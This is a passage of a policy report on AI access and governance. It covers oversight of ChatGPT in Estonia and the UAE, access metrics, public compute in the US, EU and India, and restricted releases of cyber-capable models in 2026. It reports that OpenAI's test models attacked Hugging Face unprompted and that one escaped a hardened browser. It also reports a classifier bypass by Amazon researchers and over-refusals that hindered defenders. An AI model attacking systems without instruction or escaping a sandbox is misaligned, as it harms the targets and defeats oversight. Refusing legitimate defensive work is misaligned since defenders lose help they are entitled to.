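Outsiders have more ways to scrutinise the programme in Estonia. In a study commissioned by AI Leap's own foundation, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics spent five months examining the programme and identified 12 risks, which AI Leap has published. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* includes "value drift", the risk that an app controlled by a foreign provider will convey values that conflict with Estonia's. It also warns that schools may lack the means and control to meet their legal duties. Researchers at Tartu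 and Stanford are studying how pupils use the app. Parents can also complain to the Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who has already dealt with a dispute over a child's school account, according to the Estonian Human Development Report's *Estonia’s education system in the winds of technological and legal change* (2026).

These people can judge ITI mainly by its behaviour, because OpenAI controls the underlying model. The research also focuses on learning, so a gradual change in how the app discussed politics might go unnoticed unless someone tested for it.

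For the public ChatGPT, such a test wouldn't need a court or a free press. Researchers could ask the same questions from Tallinn and from Abu Dhabi, repeating each one many times because answers vary. They could count the removal notices and look for lasting differences that no notice explained. Local volunteers might take a risk by asking, but foreign visitors could do some of the work.

Outsiders couldn't run this test on a version that only Emirati officials use. Officials could trace a decision to a rule, but they would report to the government that wrote the rule, whose national security adviser chairs G42, OpenAI's partner. OpenAI might see misuse in its own records, though it acknowledges that it may not see much of sensitive deployments. So far, outsiders know about the tuned version mainly because people involved talked to an American journalist.

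OpenAI also says that it should not deploy powerful AI systems itself where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" their use. Taken strictly, this would keep its models out of policing in any state where the overseers answer to the same ruler as the police. For schools, OpenAI advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot refuse, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, and this could be useful here too. Such evaluations would let the Estonian state check OpenAI, but in the UAE the government would be commissioning a check on a model that may repeat that government's own political line.

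## How wide access is measured and paid for

By most definitions, Estonian schools have wide access to AI. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT Edu to every secondary school in the country, and its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that over 60% of teachers use it every week. But teachers and pupils can't download the model, and using it doesn't give them the chips to build another one. Companies and governments use "access" for all of these things, so the same country can look well or badly served depending on which one they measure.

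### Six kinds of access

Access depends first on permission, because a supplier or a government with authority over it can exclude a whole country. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't sell Claude in China. The figures that companies publish on this tend to make their reach look larger than it is. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its OpenAI for Countries partnerships reached 11 countries with more than 350 million people, a figure that counts every resident, whether or not they use ChatGPT.

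Affordability is harder to judge from OpenAI's figures. ChatGPT has a free version, and the Plus subscription costs $20 a month, which is a much larger share of income in Pakistan than in Norway. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI cited the fact that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it as evidence of broad access. But the great majority of people in the world earn less than that, so the same could be true of a service used mostly by middle-class people in rich countries.

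People also need an internet connection and a model that works well in their language. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimated in late 2025 that about 6 billion people were online and 2.2 billion were not. Developers usually report language coverage as a count, which doesn't show whether an answer in Bhojpuri is as good as one in English. EKA-1, a model that the Indian government helped to fund, supports more than 100 languages, including programming languages, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. India alone has 22 officially scheduled languages and hundreds of others.

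Depth of use is what people do with a model once they have it. A university laboratory or start-up needs access to compute to train or adapt a model, and governments usually report this access in chips or chip hours.

Access to model weights is usually measured by downloads. AIKosh, the Indian government's public repository, had recorded 26,000 downloads and 11,000 registered users by December 2025, according to PIB, the government's press office. It held 331 models by July 2026. A downloaded model may sit unused or run a service for a million customers, so the download count is a poor measure of who benefits.

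### A tenth of humanity and a few heavy users

In January 2026, OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, about a tenth of the world's population and 13% of people online. OpenAI says no earlier technology spread so fast, and by this measure the company has a good claim to be putting AI in many hands.

In the weekly count, someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. To measure how much use varies, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before answering. It looked only at Plus subscribers, who all pay for the same access to reasoning models. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. Heavy users therefore probably send harder messages, and more than twice as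 many of them.

If 100 subscribers are ranked by use and the median subscriber uses 1 unit of reasoning, the lower fifty use at most 50 units in total, while the top five use at least 7 each, or at least 35 together. The top five therefore use at least 70% as much as the lower fifty combined. OpenAI didn't publish the full distribution, but if it is log-normal, a lopsided shape common in data of this kind, the top 5% would use about a third of all the reasoning and the lower half about 12%.

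OpenAI's comparison covers only paying users. It leaves out free users, whose access to reasoning is less standard, and the billions of people who don't use ChatGPT.

The ranking of countries changes with the measure too:

| Measure | Countries that OpenAI puts at or near the top |
|---|---|
| Total users | United States, India, Brazil |
| Users as a share of population | Singapore, Netherlands |
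| Reasoning per Plus subscriber | Pakistan, Morocco, Vietnam |
| Coding messages per user | Singapore |

A Pakistani minister could cite the third row to show that the country is ahead of Europe, an opponent could reply that few Pakistanis can afford the subscription, and both could be right.

### What the overhang report can show

OpenAI defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them, but it measured the gap between some users and others. If every subscriber used ChatGPT only to check spelling, the measured gap would vanish while the overhang would be enormous. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its measure is an imperfect proxy. It adds that its own employees use 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber, which suggests that even users at the 95th percentile use far less than they could. But its staff build the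 product and presumably don't pay for it, so they are an odd standard for everyone else.

Reasoning tokens measure how much work the model does, which is a poor guide to how much the user benefits. OpenAI gives the example of Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor who uses ChatGPT to draft clear replies to patients and estimates that this saves her a third of her time. Drafting letters from national guidelines probably needs little reasoning, so a user like her could benefit greatly and still rank lower in reasoning tokens than someone who spends an evening on a badly posed puzzle.

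Differences in who subscribes can also skew the country comparison. OpenAI compared more than 70 countries with large numbers of users and found that the leading ones used three times as much reasoning per subscriber as the lagging ones. If only programmers think Plus is worth the money in one country, while teachers and pensioners subscribe too in another, the first country will have the higher average even if far fewer of its people use AI. OpenAI warns of this bias in its methodology note, and it may explain much of the Pakistani and Moroccan result. The comparison also leaves out countries with few users, which include many of the places where access is worst.

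The results by task are more informative because they include everyone with an account. The average user in Singapore, the highest-ranked country for coding, sent over three times as many coding messages as the average user in a typical country. For information and creative media, the leading countries were only 46% ahead. Among people with accounts, simple uses seem to have spread fairly evenly, unlike technical ones. OpenAI lists possible reasons, including connectivity, devices, education and the mix of local industries, but doesn't test them.

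OpenAI then recommends expanding its own OpenAI for Countries program into education, health, skills and cybersecurity. The company has an obvious interest in finding that people use its product too little, but there is decent evidence for its claim that access alone isn't enough. Among employees who use ChatGPT Enterprise every month, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning, although their employers had already paid for both. Training might help these people more than a lower price would. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits those features may be quicker to adopt them.

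Outsiders cannot check any of these figures because only OpenAI has the usage records. A survey that included non-users and covered rival products would better show who is left out.

### Where the chips are

People can use a hosted model without any chips in their country, but to build one they must own or rent chips, which are distributed far more unevenly than users.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps where the largest cloud companies rent out AI chips and sorts countries into three groups. The "Compute North" hosts chips suited to training models, the "Compute South" hosts chips better suited to running them, and the "Compute Desert" has no public cloud AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large systems and finds that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. Companies'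 share had grown since 2019, while the share held by governments and universities had shrunk. The dataset relies on what owners disclose and covers only part of the world's capacity, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than the exact percentages.

A country's access to compute can differ from the number of chips it hosts. A company in Nairobi can rent chips in Ireland, while a country that hosts a large data centre may get little use of it. Under the preliminary agreement for the UAE, American companies would own four in five of the imported chips. Still, a country without chips depends on foreign sellers to grant access and set the price, and its government has less to offer researchers and small firms that cannot pay commercial rates. The United States, the European Union and India have each set up a public programme for these users.

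### America's research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the US National Science Foundation. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, models and data, which the programme assigns to researchers and educators who apply. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). The grants listing Granted AI describes the awards as free 12-month allocations, open until resources run out. The programme recruits volunteers to review requests.

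Uptake has grown quickly from a small base. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) counted over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states after 18 months. A year later, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) put the total at about 900, in all 50 states. The NSF also counts over 800 research projects and thousands of students. These figures don't show how many chips a typical team received.

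The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In September the NSF instead gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will build a single portal, train users and coordinate the contributors. The NSF's terms forbid spending the money on computers for researchers, so the grant doesn't buy any computing time, which still depends on federal machines and company donations.

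The NSF requires the centre to set up a user forum whose members elect a chair and a board, and the forum will pass users' views to the people running the programme. This is about L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, since the NSF keeps control.

GovExec describes NAIRR as becoming permanent, but Congress had not authorised a full-scale version when the NSF announced the centre in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million*. The NSF made continued funding conditional on its priorities, the centre's performance and the money available.

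### Europe's factories and gigafactories

Europe owns more of its public compute. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, oversees 19 "AI factories". Each combines an AI-ready supercomputer with staff who help small firms use it. Another 13 "antennas" offer remote access to these machines from countries or regions without one. By October 2025 the EU and participating countries had committed over €2.6 billion to the network, according to WAM's *EU expands network of AI Factories, strengthening its 'AI Continent' ambition* (2025).

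Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, can use the factories free for innovation. Other companies can pay by use, according to LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that takes part. There are three ways in:

| Route | Amount | How EuroHPC decides |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | A small trial allocation | First come, first served; about two working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months | First come, first served; about four working days |
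| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU hours over at most a year | Evaluation of proposals after fixed deadlines |

A GPU is the type of chip most developers use for AI, and a GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. The Fast Lane maximum, described in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, would keep about 23 GPUs running continuously for three months. That is enough to adapt an open-weight model to Latvian legal documents, but far too little to train a frontier model.

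Handling applications first come, first served leaves officials little room for favouritism, but a good project can lose its place to a mediocre one that applied earlier. A four-day answer suits a start-up that may run out of money in months. According to slides from the ADR Association (2025), industrial users share at most 30% of EuroHPC's portion of machine time, and winners of certain European innovation awards get priority. EuroHPC JU's July 2026 announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), gives the number of the organisation's machines and sites but not the number of firms that had used them.

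The planned gigafactories are meant for frontier-scale work. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. Up to seven consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will build and run them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU will contribute up to €500 million to each of four sites and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones, or up to €5 billion in total. Host countries must at least match the EU's contribution. The Commission hopes that the combined €10 billion will attract €20 billion more from private investors.

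The public money mostly buys computing time in advance. In a guide written before the call, EuroHPC JU said that the EU and the host state would receive a percentage of each site's capacity for five years, and that each state would decide how to share its portion. A start-up's chance of getting computing time could therefore depend on where it is based. The consortium will presumably sell the rest of the capacity at market prices, although EuroHPC promises that access will be more affordable. EuroHPC's governing board will choose the winners with help from independent experts, and the guide gives member states no role in the evaluation.

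The gigafactories are still only planned. Officials had hoped to pick the sites by the end of 2025, but the call opened in July 2026. EuroHPC then moved the deadline for the smaller sites from November 2026 to February 2027 because governments had not finished their budgets. EuroHPC's call page kept the deadline for the larger sites at 3 December 2026, although El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported an extension to 30 December. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The Commission had initially expected four or five applicants but heard from 77 projects at 60 locations. Contracts signed in 2027 would give the sites up to 18 months to open, so firms may have to wait until 2028 or later for access.

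Even then the sums will be modest. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* calculated that large American technology companies planned to spend about 20 times as much on data centres in 2026 alone. The European money covers several years, so the annual gap is wider. Europe would own the buildings and control access but would still need American chips, and the EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them.

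### India's subsidised chips

India subsidises chips that private cloud companies own. In March 2024 its cabinet approved ₹103.72 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, about 44% of it for compute. By June 2026 providers had made more than 45,000 chips available. Start-ups, small firms, researchers, students and government bodies can apply to use them.

The advertised price of about ₹65 an hour is an average across all kinds of chip, and a team that wants to train a model needs the expensive ones. Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* quotes the government's price for the Nvidia H100 as ₹92. An unsigned analysis on veda.ng gives the lowest bid for that chip as ₹153 an hour on demand, which a 40% subsidy would reduce to almost exactly the government's price. Providers' bids averaged 42% below market prices before any subsidy, according to a parliamentary answer (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

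The government may pay the whole compute bill for teams building foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), according to an unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. But according to press reports that veda.ng repeats, Sarvam AI, the best-known case, received ₹98.68 crore towards a ₹246.71 crore bill (40%), and the government could convert its support into a stake of 1% to 2% in the company.

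Officials select the projects. By August 2026 they had approved 237 for subsidised compute and 20 proposals for models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The model builders keep their intellectual property. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* gives a breakdown from March, when there were 190 projects. Government bodies had 78, more than any other group, although the government describes the scheme as "democratising" access. Start-ups and small firms had 76, academic researchers 27, early-stage researchers 4 and students 5.

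The number of chips is also a poor measure of use. The 237 projects had approval for 9.3 million GPU hours, which would occupy 45,000 chips for about nine days. That total probably leaves out some of the model builders, since Sarvam's reported deal alone, for 4,096 H100 chips for six months, comes to about 18 million hours. Veda.ng gives second-hand figures from an Economic Times report of an official letter to providers. According to that report, providers had committed 33,099 chips, the programme had assigned 12,638 and users were running 7,418. In October Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the providers would probably sell capacity abroad. Idle chips would be one reason to do so, and better prices another.

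Funding has also arrived slowly. The agency running the mission had received ₹401 crore by February 2026, under 4% of the budget, according to veda.ng's reading of a parliamentary reply.

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the physicist Sahdev (2026) doubts that the chips were worth subsidising, because computing gets cheaper every year without public money, whereas nobody but the government will collect good data in India's many languages. He is right that the subsidy mostly provides compute a few years sooner. But those years matter to a start-up competing now, and the amount of compute a leading model needs can rise even as the price of a given chip falls. If the reported use is accurate, the stronger argument for his view is that India already has more subsidised chips than its approved projects can use.

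### Public compute or a free account

Companies provide free access to far more people than any public programme does. OpenAI says it offers ChatGPT free because everyone should be able to take part in the opportunities AI creates. Hundreds of millions of people use it, while public compute programmes support some 900 American teams and 237 Indian projects. The two kinds of access serve different needs, so these figures are only partly comparable. A tenant who needs a contract explained has no use for a thousand GPU hours, and a linguist who wants to train a speech model for Sámi can't do it with a chatbot account. Seger and colleagues distinguish democratising the use of AI, which free accounts do, from democratising its development, which public compute does.

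Companies also give away credits. OpenAI offers them to start-ups in Greece and Italy. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits through NAIRR for research on drugs, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. The offer did not cover studies of bias in Microsoft's products. Projects could run only from October 2025 to mid-June 2026, which was too short for work that took a year.

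| Form of access | Who pays | Who chooses the users | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT account | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, or a government with authority over it |
| Microsoft's credits through NAIRR | Microsoft | Reviewers, within subjects set for the offer | Microsoft, by not renewing the offer |
| NAIRR as a whole | Federal agencies and donors | Reviewers, under the NSF | Congress, the NSF, or donors who stop giving |
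| EU AI factories | The EU and participating countries | EuroHPC, under published rules | The same governments, through their budgets |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | The EU, host states and investors | Each state for its share, the operator for the rest | The operator, at the risk of penalties; governments after five years |
| India's subsidised chips | The government and the user | Officials | The government, or a provider that sells elsewhere |

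In a working democracy, public programmes have better safeguards than companies' free plans. Voters can punish a government that closes a popular service, legislators can question ministers about it, and applicants can see the rules. Most criticism of India's programme relies on figures that its parliament obtained. OpenAI's users have no comparable way to make the company explain a change in its free plan.

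The protection is weaker than it looks, because governments also change their minds and most of these programmes depend on private suppliers. NAIRR would shrink if its partners gave less. The EU's planned contracts are the firmest, since operators would have to complete every funded phase, but most of the public money will come from an EU budget that only starts in 2028.

Public compute also makes users dependent on the state. In a country where officials choose the projects, a team that wants to build a tool for tracking police abuse has to ask the government for the chips. EuroHPC's first-come rule would protect that team better than a panel of officials. So would a free commercial account, as long as the company kept offering it and the government didn't block it. A researcher in an autocracy may therefore be safer with sponsorship from a foreign company than with a generous national programme,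 even though the company can withdraw it without notice.

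## Who decides when the strongest models are withheld

Free accounts and subsidised chips don't help someone who needs a model that its developer or a government considers too dangerous to share. In 2026 this mostly concerned models that were good at hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic gave only vetted customers access to those skills. In June the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models offline worldwide and asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of one of its own.

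### OpenAI's tiers for Astra

Tiered access suits hacking skills because defenders and attackers need the same skills. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software, and the request often doesn't show which of them sent it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a broad goal. In tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

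OpenAI decided to release Astra to the public with stronger safeguards and to keep its most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, the testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The company planned to widen this access through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for security work. OpenAI's help pages from late November show how little had changed for Blue users by then:

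| Access | Who can get it | Astra's behaviour on security work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals |

An even more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval on top of Red.

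OpenAI vets applicants itself, considering their identity, the risks, the intended use and how far they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It doesn't say how it weighs these factors, so an applicant can't predict the result. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, and pass an identity check. The help pages set no nationality requirement, but Daybreak isn't available in every region, and the pages don't list the excluded regions.

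A rejected individual can sometimes retry verification, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. In August, some approved users lost access because of a technical fault at OpenAI. One of them wrote in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that OpenAI had admitted the error and asked for a new identity check, which then returned "ineligible". This is one person's account, but OpenAI confirms the fault on its help page, apologises for it and warns that reapplying may not restore access.

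Refusing too much also hinders defenders. In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face deal with the attack, so the company used a Chinese open-source model instead. Many other defenders complained of refusals, and in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

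The first pillar of OpenAI's cybersecurity plan is "Democratizing cyber defense". In Seger and colleagues' terms, this democratises use among people OpenAI trusts, but the defenders who apply have no say in the criteria for access.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos, with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a coalition of critical infrastructure companies. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that anyone who got past them would usually reach only harmless material.

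Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, some of which are foreign. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes restoring their access but does not explain how Anthropic selects partners or whether a rejected organisation can appeal.

### Eighteen days in June

Ten days before the government acted against these models, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation. The order told agencies to design a framework by 1 August under which developers would consult the government before releasing frontier models (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It provided for classified tests by the National Security Agency (Ropes & Gray, 2026), and companies could offer early access for up to 30 days. The order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models (Alston & Bird).

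Then Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily and he refused, according to a Politico report cited in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable or Mythos inside or outside the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

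Two days earlier, Amodei had called for an agency with the power to block unsafe models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic still accepted that the government should have this power, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the problem. Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. It reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same attack code. These were Anthropic's own tests, but more than 100 independent security experts eventually signed a letter supporting its position.

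On 18 June, four House members from both parties also asked Lutnick for an explanation. They sent him 12 questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), about what tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the order and who would make that decision. They asked for answers by 26 June.

On that day Commerce let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The new classifier also blocks ordinary programming requests more often.

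### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Officials have fairly regularly sent these letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. They don't have to invite public comment first, though they normally would for a general rule. The June letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

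Lutnick cited two legal bases. One was a regulation on exports for military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this odd, because the letter covered every foreign national and didn't identify a military use. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

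Even with that authority, Commerce had to show that an export was taking place. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users receive answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights or code. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

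Commerce could reply that users can copy a model by distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay counters that programmers can also reconstruct source code from compiled software, yet the rules don't treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Lawfare was more favourable to the department and considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The text of the rules seems to support the essay's reading, because under Commerce's argument almost any online service that someone could imitate would be an export.

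Gizmodo reported that the letter also did not mention cybersecurity, the reason most people had heard. The public first read the letter when Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June.

### Users abroad

The order treated allies and adversaries alike. It covered British users even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else, and some American organisations regained access to Mythos first. The chip rules, by contrast, have long favoured close partners over China, so a Norwegian buyer of Nvidia chips had more protection than a Norwegian user of these models.

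Companies inside the United States also had to consider their workers' nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find out which foreign employees and contractors could access the two models, including through software that sends requests to Claude automatically.

Some of the damage lasted after Fable came back. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that potential customers, especially in Europe, concluded that depending on American frontier models for anything essential might be unwise. The most capable open models they could use instead were Chinese, and some American officials might later restrict those too.

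### A request that OpenAI couldn't easily refuse

On 26 June, the day Mythos began to return, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but didn't release them to the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the government had requested a limited preview for "trusted partners" whose participation the company had "shared with the government". But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that Altman had told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, and found no published criteria for choosing them.

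DW reported that officials worried foreign armies or spies could use such models to find flaws in software. OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure, because it kept the best tools from defenders and "global partners". OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below the Critical level.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company said it would release them to everyone two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when to release their models.

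Kahn called this a licensing system that the government officially denies having. The description was reasonable, because OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a rival's models on 90 minutes' notice. But OpenAI could formally have refused, and even without a threat it had a strong commercial reason to stay on good terms with officials.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and Altman

The administration's conflict with Anthropic began before Fable. In February, the Pentagon cut ties with the company over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would blacklist Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which no administration had done to an American company before. Lawfare later called the move legally dubious.

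Altman, whose company had just signed its own Pentagon contract, defended the government at an investor conference in early March. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* quotes him as saying, "The government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies." He thought it would be bad for society if companies stopped working for the government because they disliked who was in charge.

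Altman was right that companies shouldn't overrule an elected government. If an army relied on one supplier's model, an unelected chief executive could block a lawful operation. But Anthropic was refusing to sell on certain terms, and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, as it did. Blacklisting Anthropic went beyond choosing another supplier, because it punished the company for refusing. Altman also set limits, since OpenAI kept control of its safety systems under its Pentagon contract.

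Gizmodo asked which government Altman meant. OpenAI operates in nearly every country. Canadian officials had recently demanded changes after learning that the company had flagged a future mass shooter's account without telling the police, but another government might want OpenAI to share less with the police. Altman's principle doesn't settle such a conflict, and in an autocracy it would put the company under a ruler whom voters cannot remove. OpenAI's July national security principles partly deal with this by requiring the company to consider how a government is held to account.

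### Company, executive or regulator

A company, a president's administration, and a legislature or independent regulator could each decide who gets a dangerous model. The United States has no regulator with this power, so the last column describes what a statute could provide.

| | Company | Executive | Legislature or independent regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | To owners and customers; needn't explain a refusal | To voters at elections, and to Congress and courts afterwards | To courts and the public, under published rules |
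| Speed | Can act at once | 90 minutes to impose the Fable order, 18 days to lift it | Slow to write the rules; an agency could then act quickly |
| Expertise | Knows its own model best, but has sales at stake | Has intelligence and test staff, but needs the company's help | Would have to hire or borrow experts |
| People outside the country | Can serve them on its own terms | Can shut them all out with one letter | Cannot vote, but a statute could give them notice and a way to object |

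Companies have the best technical knowledge, but they can still miss what their models do. OpenAI didn't learn that its models had attacked Hugging Face until a week later. Commercial interests can also distort a company's judgement in either direction, since it may want to release a product early or to advertise how dangerous it is.

The executive is the best choice in an emergency. If a model were helping attackers shut down a power grid, a parliamentary debate would take too long. Officials may also know about threats that a company doesn't. The Fable order shows the weakness of this arrangement, because the officials who judged the danger also decided how much evidence to show and when to end the order.

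A legislature would be too slow to rule on each release, but it could set the criteria once and empower an agency to apply them. The agency could issue urgent orders that would expire after a few weeks unless the agency published its reasons, with secret details going to a court. This would preserve most of the speed. But Congress would have to be willing to pass the law, and the agency could still become too close to the companies it oversees.

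None of the three gives foreigners a vote. Altman has proposed a partial remedy, an American-led system in which at least Western governments share standards in return for access, perhaps beginning with the G7. This might give British and French users some protection against a sudden cut-off, but Brazilian and Indian users would have none unless the group admitted their countries.

### Can a secret order be democratic?

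Defenders of the Fable order can argue that an elected president's administration issued it under a law passed by Congress, and that it was open to legal challenge, as when the company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. They can add that voters had given the administration the job of protecting them, which included keeping some things secret.

That gives the order more democratic authority than a decision by Anthropic would have had. But an election authorises a government to use only the powers it has, and it was doubtful that Congress had given Commerce this power. The 2018 Act requires public notice and consultation across government before officials identify an emerging technology for control, and the House members asked whether Commerce had done either. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials over the next two weeks, but its ordinary customers could not, and even members of Congress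 had to ask what standard the model had failed and who could restore access. Weak congressional control of the president had already helped lower V-Dem's score for the United States, and the Fable order raised the same concern.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out revenge. In a leaked message in March, Amodei blamed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic partly on its failure to donate to Trump or praise him, though he later apologised for the tone. Kahn thinks Amodei was probably right. A less political explanation for the difference between the two companies in June is that Anthropic had already released its model and refused to withdraw it, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched and agreed to wait. Outsiders could have judged between these explanations if the reasons had been published.

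They would also have let experts check the danger. After the episode, Anthropic proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is for others to find. If Anthropic's tests were correct, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on added capability, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic is drafting this framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so someone other than the companies it covers would have to approve it before it could count as a public standard.

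The GPT-5.6 request was worse democratically, although it did less harm. Commerce signed its letter to Anthropic, so Congress could question the letter and the company could challenge it in court. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI attributed the delay to the government, while the White House said that release decisions belonged to companies, so voters who disliked the delay couldn't tell whom to hold responsible.

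### OpenAI's help for oversight bodies

On 18 August, OpenAI launched an initiative promising $5 million in support to the public bodies that oversee governments' use of AI in national security. It argued that reviewers who work through records by hand can't keep up with systems that act at machine speed. In its July principles, OpenAI had described itself as "not elected" and no substitute for such bodies.

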